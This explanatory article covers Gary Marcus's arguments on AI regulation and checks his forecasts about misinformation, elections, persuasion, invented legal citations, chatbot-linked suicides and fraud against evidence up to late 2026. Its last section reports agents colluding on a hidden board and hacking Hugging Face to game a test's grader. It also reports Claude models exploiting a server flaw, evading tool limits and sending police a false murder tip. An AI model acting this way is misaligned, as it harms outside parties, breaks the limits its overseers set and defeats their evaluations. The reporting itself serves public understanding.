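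Marcus accepted that rules lag behind technology, and called the gap in speed between AI and government the fundamental challenge. Welch thought Congress could never keep up, so he wanted an agency, which could change its rules without a new statute. Montgomery preferred to start with existing regulators, so that nobody had to wait for a new one before acting on present harms. Senator Chris Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the powers they needed.

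A safety case requirement stays useful for longer than a list of forbidden features, because the company has to argue that the product it is releasing is safe. But review takes time. The FDA aims to review a standard drug application in about ten months, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model under review.

### Should governments regulate uses and leave research alone?

LeCun has argued that governments should regulate products that use AI, not research and development. At the hearing, Montgomery argued for a related approach she called "precision regulation", with strict rules for uses that could do great harm, lighter rules for other uses, and none for the technology itself. The argument for this approach is that rules on training would also burden university groups, which usually hurt nobody by training a model.

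Hirono objected that the same program can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at how a program is used can't easily tell in advance which rules apply. People also use general chatbots as doctors or therapists, even when they aren't sold for that purpose, so Marcus wanted tight rules on medical and psychiatric advice.

In 2023 Marcus was otherwise closer to LeCun than his signature on the pause letter suggested. He told Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment until companies had good safety cases. When Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not stop, Marcus agreed that research had to continue to keep pace with them. This position fits his worries better than the letter did, but it depends on separating research from deployment. If researchers test an AI agent with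 open access to the internet, its mistakes can harm outsiders before the company has released anything.

### Is liability enough?

Hawley suggested that instead of creating an agency, Congress could simply let anyone harmed by generative AI sue its maker in federal court. He argued that the threat of enormous damages would make companies careful. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade and that existing law had gaps. For example, he said, courts had no good way to deal with mass misinformation, such as the billions of false items a foreign government might produce. Marcus answered "in some ways" when Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress.

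The argument came up again in September 2026, when the investor Joe Lonsdale gave an interview in which he called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation. Another investor, David Sacks, circulated the interview. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), Marcus agreed that AI companies should be liable but saw no reason for liability to replace regulation, since aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also combine government standards with verification, incident reporting and liability. By then Hawley himself supported both regulation and liability, and had proposed a bipartisan framework for AI.

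There is a good case for liability, because a court only has to establish who caused the damage after it happens, while a regulator has to foresee it. The company also usually knows its product better than any official does. But lawsuits, like market pressure, work best against harms that victims can trace, so they would do little about anonymous propaganda. In a large enough disaster, the damages would exceed everything the company owns, so liability would give it no additional reason to prevent even larger disasters, where caution matters most.

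Marcus overstated his case when he wrote that without the right regulation "liability is pointless". Montgomery had pointed out at the 2023 hearing that a lender that discriminates is already responsible, whether it relied on a person or an AI tool. The stronger reading of Marcus's argument is that standards and incident reports help lawsuits, because a court can ask whether a company met the standards, and the reports give victims the evidence they need.

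### From the hearing to a boycott

Marcus left the Senate hopeful. The next day, Bloomberg's *AI Leader Sees a Rare Chance in Congress for Wins on Regulation* (2023) reported that he saw unusual purpose and speed in Congress, which had dithered for years over social media.

Gary Marcus addressed the public instead of senators in his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. He repeated many earlier demands, including transparency, liability, an AI agency and international governance, but gave much more attention to how technology companies influence opinion and policy, and urged citizens to put pressure on their governments. In May 2026, he co-wrote a commentary in Fortune about the country's 1,200 AI bills and the lack of a good way to judge them.

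On September 9, 2026, Marcus wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that he had lost faith in the government. Nothing substantial had come to a vote since his testimony, and he thought the White House was too close to OpenAI to act. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had just estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus did not expect extinction, but he thought the companies had admitted to doing something dangerous without public consent or a serious plan. He called for a public boycott as a last resort.

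His complaint about Congress was slightly too harsh. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Neither vote created anything like the review or the agency he had asked for.

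He also asked for a pause on building, "or at least deploying", what he called incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people can't trust or align with human values. Until somebody solved that problem, companies should also stop giving such systems access to the internet. He wanted no permanent ban, even on superintelligence. (Researchers on takeover risk use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

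This goes well beyond what Marcus wanted in 2023. He describes LLMs as "never trustworthy", so by his own standard the pause would cover every product built around one. He had earlier answered the worry about foreign rivals by saying that research could carry on, but that answer no longer works if construction stops. His new answer was "It is time to make a deal with China." He also quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether anyone was sure that China's government wanted to build an AI it could not control. That is a fair question, but a government might still build one by mistake, or because it believed it could control it.

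The technical standard he proposed is harder to defend. He wanted developers to make determinism their central mission, and observed that no search engine or route planner had ever unexpectedly hacked a website. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test but not necessarily correct. The faulty trading program that Marcus had cited in 2014 was conventional software. Developers can remove most of the randomness from an LLM by always choosing the most likely next word, but it will then repeat the same mistakes. A route planner is safe largely because it can only suggest routes.

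People can start a boycott without a legislature. It can cut companies' revenue and show politicians that voters care. It would do less to reduce harm directly, because the people most likely to join are already wary of chatbots, while swindlers and propagandists would keep using them.

### The argument over self-regulation

That autumn Marcus often argued on television that the companies could not police themselves. After a BBC appearance, he recalled in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) that Altman had answered "You shouldn't" when a reporter asked him three years earlier why the public should trust him.

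By then, President Trump had rejected calls for more oversight, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading companies should slow down, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Trump met technology executives on September 29 and said the United States must not lose its lead over China. That evening, Marcus gave PBS News the interview published as *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A lesson plan based on it, PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026), includes a question about when he thinks the country should establish independent evaluators, the same kind of outside check he had requested in 2023. On October 5, Marcus told Fox Business that the White House's safety frameworks were also insufficient, as Moriarty reported.

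The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks the same day. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists three industry whistleblowers and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the expected witnesses. Marcus is not among those named.

### What exists in late 2026

The federal government came closest to Marcus's proposals in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In mid-September 2026 Congress had still not agreed on meaningful safeguards, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). California has gone further, with a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

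The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, as Montgomery recommended. The final version, agreed after ChatGPT's release, also has rules for general-purpose models themselves. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026.

| Marcus's request in 2023 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review before wide release | No general federal requirement | Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, but need no approval before release |
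| Agency that can recall a system | No dedicated federal agency | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers |
| Disclosure of training data | No general federal rule; California requires some disclosure | Makers must publish a summary |
| Liability for harm | Existing law; no general federal statute on AI liability | Updated product liability rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, cover software |

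In 2025, the United Nations decided to set up a scientific panel on AI. It resembles the climate panel that Coons had mentioned at the hearing, which establishes what is happening and leaves the response to governments. The AI panel can't inspect a laboratory or stop a release.

Europe has adopted much of the oversight Marcus wanted after a model is released, but far less of what he wanted before release. The Commission can act against a model already in use, but a company may release a new one to 100 million people without first persuading an outside expert that it is safe.

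## Have the warnings about false and harmful output come true?

Marcus wanted outside review of AI systems because he expected them to cause specific kinds of harm. His December 2022 essay in Scientific American warned of "an avalanche of misinformation", and over the next six months he made narrower forecasts about elections, public opinion, deaths and fraud. There is now enough evidence to judge the election forecasts fairly confidently. The evidence on deaths and fraud shows that people have been harmed, but not how much of that harm would have happened without AI.

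### The 2024 elections

In an April 5, 2023 interview with Marketplace, *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says*, Marcus predicted that the 2024 election would be "a train wreck". He expected people to put out fake news stories, with photographs, that looked as if they came from real publications, and to make so many variations of each that nobody could tell the difference. He feared the public would end up believing nothing.

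He didn't say what would count as a train wreck. The forecast was that convincing fakes would be cheap and plentiful, and that they would mislead voters or destroy trust in real news. These two predictions have turned out differently.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had doubted in 2023 that LLMs would cause a flood of propaganda. In December 2024 they published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, after going through every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For the other 39 they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count that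 found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common in the American campaign as AI fakes.

The most notorious deceptive case was a January 2024 robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have done the same. But an impersonator would have charged more than $1, so Marcus was right that the price of a good fake was falling sharply. The legal risk remained, however, and *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content with AI, found that influencers and consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, partly to limit legal trouble and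 damage to their reputations.

The review is limited because both the WIRED database and a similar list of 133 cases from the German Marshall Fund contain only fakes that somebody noticed and recognised as AI. Neither list would include a machine-written article that passed for a real one, and Marcus's forecast centred on such articles. The review also estimates costs one fake at a time, which doesn't address the quantity of fakes. On quantity, Kapoor and Narayanan argue separately that extra fakes compete for the same readers, who are mostly partisans and already agree with the message.

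Other observers also found little effect. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Another researcher, Daniel Schiff, though, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. That is real damage, but "train wreck" was a poor forecast, since nobody has shown that AI changed the result of a major election in 2024.

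### Etzioni's deepfake detector

Oren Etzioni, a skeptic whose 2016 survey had played down superintelligence, shared Marcus's fear. In January 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit, to help journalists and fact-checkers identify political deepfakes. Users of the free service pasted in a link to a social media post, and the site ran the picture, video or recording through several detection programs and reported whether they found signs of manipulation.

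TrueMedia.org put its accuracy at about 90 percent, but the tool's usefulness depends on how many of the items people submit are fake. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time on both real and fake items. If 500 of 1,000 submissions are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 real items, so most of its warnings are correct. If only 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 real items, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. The tool can therefore help a reporter check a suspicious clip, but it would work badly as a filter on everything people post.

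Etzioni closed the service in January 2025, after the election, and released its code for others to use. The project fits his earlier views. He had always supported regulating particular uses of AI, and someone can fear how people will use voice cloning without expecting machines to take over.

### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 the tools were far better, and American campaigns used them openly. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published in May, reported at least $19.7 million of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 such ads and just under $80 million of spending by September. These are minimum figures, because the researchers relied on news reports, disclaimers and what they could spot themselves.

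The final total was at least $187 million, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it, and they did badly in the election. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is suggestive at best, since many other things influenced voters and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also concluded that the ads had little effect. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

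One operation in 2026 came close to what Marcus had described. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October report that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Marcus had expected imitations of real publications, but these stories appeared in real ones, which made them harder to dismiss. OpenAI's report gives no evidence that the stories influenced readers.

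Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

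Britain has seen similar fakes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) analysed 112 examples, 58 of which misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or believed, most often by imitating them in video or audio. These figures describe the mix of fakes people have collected, but don't measure how many voters saw or believed them.

Marcus's fear that people would stop believing anything is the hardest part of his forecast to test, because a count of deepfakes can't measure lost trust in genuine evidence. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts shared this fear before the midterms, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that politicians can now dismiss embarrassing footage as fake. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and write that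 fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain.

In nearly all these cases, the AI did what its user wanted. The exception is when a chatbot gives a voter a wrong answer to an honest question. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute such errors to hallucination and other limits of the technology.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Marcus warned that chatbots might shift their users' opinions without anyone intending it. The results of two large experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on how easily a chatbot can shift opinions even when people intend it to.

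*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a person who argued for it, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000.

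The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. It also raised more money when researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

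The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions changed. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

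That bears on Marcus's remark that made-up claims are a virtue for propagandists. Falsehood made the arguments neither more nor less persuasive, and a persuader who needn't be accurate can produce more claims. An earlier experiment, which LSE summarises, checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots and found that arguments tended to become less accurate as they became denser with information, and that the densest were the most persuasive.

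Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third did too, but then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

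Both results can be true because persuasion requires a person to receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argued that any comparison with ordinary campaigning has to count both steps. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to have a conversation, so the experiment measured how many people accept an argument once they are paying attention. Velez's covert chatbot had to wait for the user to mention the policy. The open conversation in the same experiment worked very well, so the users were not unusually stubborn.

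Exposure may not explain the whole gap. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose probably argues more gently, and some early effects may have faded before the eight weeks were over. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Campaigns met the same obstacle in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covered campaigns that used AI to hold text conversations with voters. In one campaign, Tadepalli notes, only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as Velez's open one, only about 360 people would change their view.

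AI can clearly persuade people who are willing to listen, but there is little evidence that it has moved public opinion at scale. That could change if people start to discuss politics with chatbots often and at length. Velez's experiment doesn't test exactly what Marcus warned of, because its chatbot had instructions to persuade. An unintended bias might be weaker on any one question but could affect many questions at once.

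When someone tells a model to mislead people, the harm comes from the model following that instruction, and a refusal can prevent it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it. But a simple instruction to say only accurate things greatly weakened the effect, a later correction reversed it, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to take part.

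### False answers about the news

Marcus also expected chatbots to give false answers to people who asked questions in good faith. He feared that these answers would kill Stack Overflow, and activity there did fall sharply. In 2024 the economist Maria del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors estimated that it had fallen by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to the chatbot or less use for it. The most likely reason is that programmers found ChatGPT useful and began taking their questions to it instead, so Marcus was probably wrong about the cause of the decline.

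The largest test of chatbots' answers about current affairs is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 of these broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and judged more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, the figure in the headline of beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

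The 45 percent includes answers with poor sourcing, so it is not a rate of false statements. Library Learning Space reports that 31 percent of answers had serious problems with sources, such as a missing or wrong attribution, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If the journalists judged equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

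The audit followed a smaller BBC study from February 2025, and the EBU reported some improvement between the two. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Repeat tests matter because the companies have since replaced the models the journalists tested, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often today's assistants are wrong. Tests by other organizations would also help, because the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for the public's attention.

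These problems are errors that involve no malicious user, so they are the kind of harm that "mediocre AI" describes best. But the audit counted only bad answers and did not measure how many people believed them or acted on them. Chatbots also do better on some subjects than on others. Costello and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI persuasion found little hallucination, and they quote a review that concluded ChatGPT had not become a "bullshit generator" on prominent scientific questions.

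### Invented citations in court

Courts provide an unusually good record of people acting on false answers. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The decision is among the earliest entries in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of similar decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

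The list has grown quickly. An early notice, beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, reported 121 cases. By the end of December 2025 there were about 712 decisions, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American (Vaquill, 2026). It had grown by an average of about five cases a day since the end of 2025. A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

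*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They often use AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they may not know how to look up a case, so they have more excuse than a lawyer does. Whether or not the filer was a lawyer, the model made the error and the person filed it without a proper check, so the cases illustrate both halves of Marcus's warning.

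A count of incidents like this list cannot show whether AI is getting less reliable. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of uses, and nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. Suppose that in one year people file 1 million documents written with AI, that 0.2 percent contain an invented case, and that judges notice 30 percent of those and write about them. The list grows by 600. The next year people file 6 million, and only 0.1 percent contain an invented case. If judges notice the same share, the list grows by 1,800, three times as much as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

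Courts and opposing lawyers probably also catch a larger share of invented cases than they did in 2023, because they now know what to look for. Charlotin warns that his list covers only decisions, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which analyzed American lawyers' cases, warned that its sample was not comprehensive and had gone out of date almost immediately.

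AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. But these figures don't show how many documents each associate wrote with it.

To measure how often a tool hallucinates, researchers have to choose a set of questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that did this for specialised legal research tools, which search a database of real documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. These figures apply only to the versions the researchers tested, and they include both invented cases and misdescriptions of real ones.

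The count still shows that somebody put invented material before a court more than 2,000 times and that a judge had to deal with it. Marcus's argument was partly about such totals. The list includes only mistakes that somebody caught, so it would leave out an invented case that went unnoticed and helped to decide a dispute, which would do more harm.

### Vulnerable users

In late December 2022, Marcus wrote in WIRED that 2023 might bring the first death by chatbot. He expected the cause to be hard to prove. The Belgian man's death became public three months later. If a link between his conversations with a chatbot and his death is enough, the forecast came true.

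Several American families have since gone to court. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss most of the case, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the lawsuit and several similar ones. Because of the settlement, no court decided what had caused his death.

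Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

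The transcripts in these cases are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote, and can show that a system missed plain signs of danger or gave help it should have refused. But they don't establish what would have happened otherwise, because people in despair are more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to take their own lives.

The number of cases can't settle the question either. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and roughly nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 72,000 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it beforehand. Also in October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may be alive because of what ChatGPT told them,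 and they do not appear in any lawsuit. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot, or similar chatbots with different safeguards.

These harms seem to come only partly from error. A safeguard that fails is an error, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. But a chatbot can also be dangerous partly because it is good company, as in the Belgian case, and one that answers a desperate person's questions is doing what its user asked. A more capable model could be safer if it recognised the danger, or more harmful if it only became better company.

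### Fraud

Official figures show that fraud has grown since Marcus took up Europol's warning about it in March 2023. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to it in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, 25 percent more than in 2023. The number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before. (The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.)

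A rise in the share of people who lose money could mean that scams have become more convincing, that people who see through them no longer bother to report them, or that criminals have moved to more lucrative kinds of fraud. Neither total shows how many of the criminals used AI. The US Treasury's financial crimes office reported in November 2024 that banks were describing more suspected deepfakes, especially fake identity documents, but those reports also cover only what people noticed.

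The harm is clearer in individual cases. In early 2024, criminals used deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues on a video call to trick a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million.

Fraud is a more plausible danger than election propaganda because a swindler needs few successes. A reply rate of 1.7 percent is useless to a campaign that has to move thousands of votes, but it could make a swindler rich. Kapoor and Narayanan treated the four scams in the election database as a separate problem, and accepted that more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing. The harm comes from AI doing what its user wants, so better models will make it worse unless their makers or the banks find ways to stop it.

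### Forecasts and outcomes

| Marcus's forecast | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable chatbots will cause an avalanche of misinformation | December 2022 | Frequent errors in news answers in 2025; more than 2,000 court decisions on invented material | Good on errors in 2025; weak on total harm |
| Wrong answers from ChatGPT may kill Stack Overflow | December 2022 | Activity collapsed, probably because programmers asked chatbots instead | Good on the decline; moderate on the cause |
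| 2023 may bring the first death linked to a chatbot | December 2022 | One reported in March 2023; more deaths and lawsuits since | Strong on the link; weak on the cause |
| LLMs will make fraud larger and more convincing | March 2023 | Reported losses have risen; some very large deepfake frauds | Strong for single cases; weak on AI's share of losses |
| Manipulation will make the 2024 election a train wreck | April 2023 | Cheap fakes appeared, but nobody has shown that they changed a major result | Moderate on votes; weak on machine-written text and public trust |
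| Chatbots may shift users' opinions without anyone intending it | May 2023 | Large shifts after open persuasion; about 1 point after eight weeks of covert persuasion | Strong on deliberate persuasion; little on unintended influence |

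## Do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show unreliability or capability?

Most of Marcus's early forecasts were about text, such as false news, bad advice and invented sources. The failures that caused the most alarm in 2026 came from AI agents, which can act on other people's computers. Marcus saw these failures as more of the unreliability he had warned about, while others thought they showed that AI had become dangerously capable.

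Part of the disagreement is about what "unreliable" means. Suppose you ask an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome within a budget. It might quote a fare that doesn't exist, which is an error of fact. It might follow the budget instruction one day and ignore it the next, which is inconsistency. Or it might get a very low price by logging in with an airline employee's password. That is overreach, used here to mean competently doing something nobody asked for.

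Skeptics first warned about factual errors, which better models make less often. The incidents of 2026 mostly involve agents acting inconsistently or overreaching, and an agent has to be capable to overreach seriously.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. During the test, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, and broke into its servers. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

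Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

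The agents were trying to pass their test. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the ExploitGym programs can't be attacked in the specified way, so an agent given one of those could pass only by cheating. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, says the agents took four hours to find a way to produce the right answer to any exercise. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

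OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers and passed, so the attack was partly based on a factual mistake. The mistake was understandable, because the published code for ExploitGym does penalise answers obtained in the wrong way, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

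OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and their recorded reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to all of them and were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Of the 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. One agent that came across the attack decided it was malicious and stayed out.

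The agents were skilled, but their judgment was erratic. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Some set off false alarms, and one impersonated another by accident. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind a small part of the attack, and saw similar lapses. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

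OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation, agreed to its seven questions, and could remove confidential material. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There is good evidence of what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but the agreed questions did not cover how their training had produced this behaviour.

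### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of incidents involving the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a fee or a token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

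Most of the incidents involved what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as set, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The cases Anthropic described in detail arose during ordinary work, such as searching the web and collecting data, not during hacking exercises.

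The best-known case required almost no skill. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia with a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's message, in which it said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

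Claude had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. A person with the same instructions would have known not to pose as a witness to a murder. Marcus and Davis had described this failing in 2019, when they complained that AI takes instructions too literally and misses the intent. The tip is also a clear example of the risk Marcus sees in mediocre AI, because a model with poor judgment had access to a real police form.

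Anthropic thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give agents vague tasks every day.

### Marcus's reading

On September 9, after the first disclosures and a month before the false tip became public, Marcus published the essay in which he called for a boycott. He wrote that current and near-future machines were a problem because they were too unreliable to trust, not because they were "too smart", and that people were quickly giving them too much power to affect the world. Since 2022 he had compared such systems to bulls in a china shop, powerful but reckless. He thought a catastrophe was a real possibility, for example if AI hacked and destroyed critical infrastructure.

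Marcus also took insiders' warnings more seriously than many critics of the industry did. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes his reaction to Jacob Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but found his account disconcerting and plausible.

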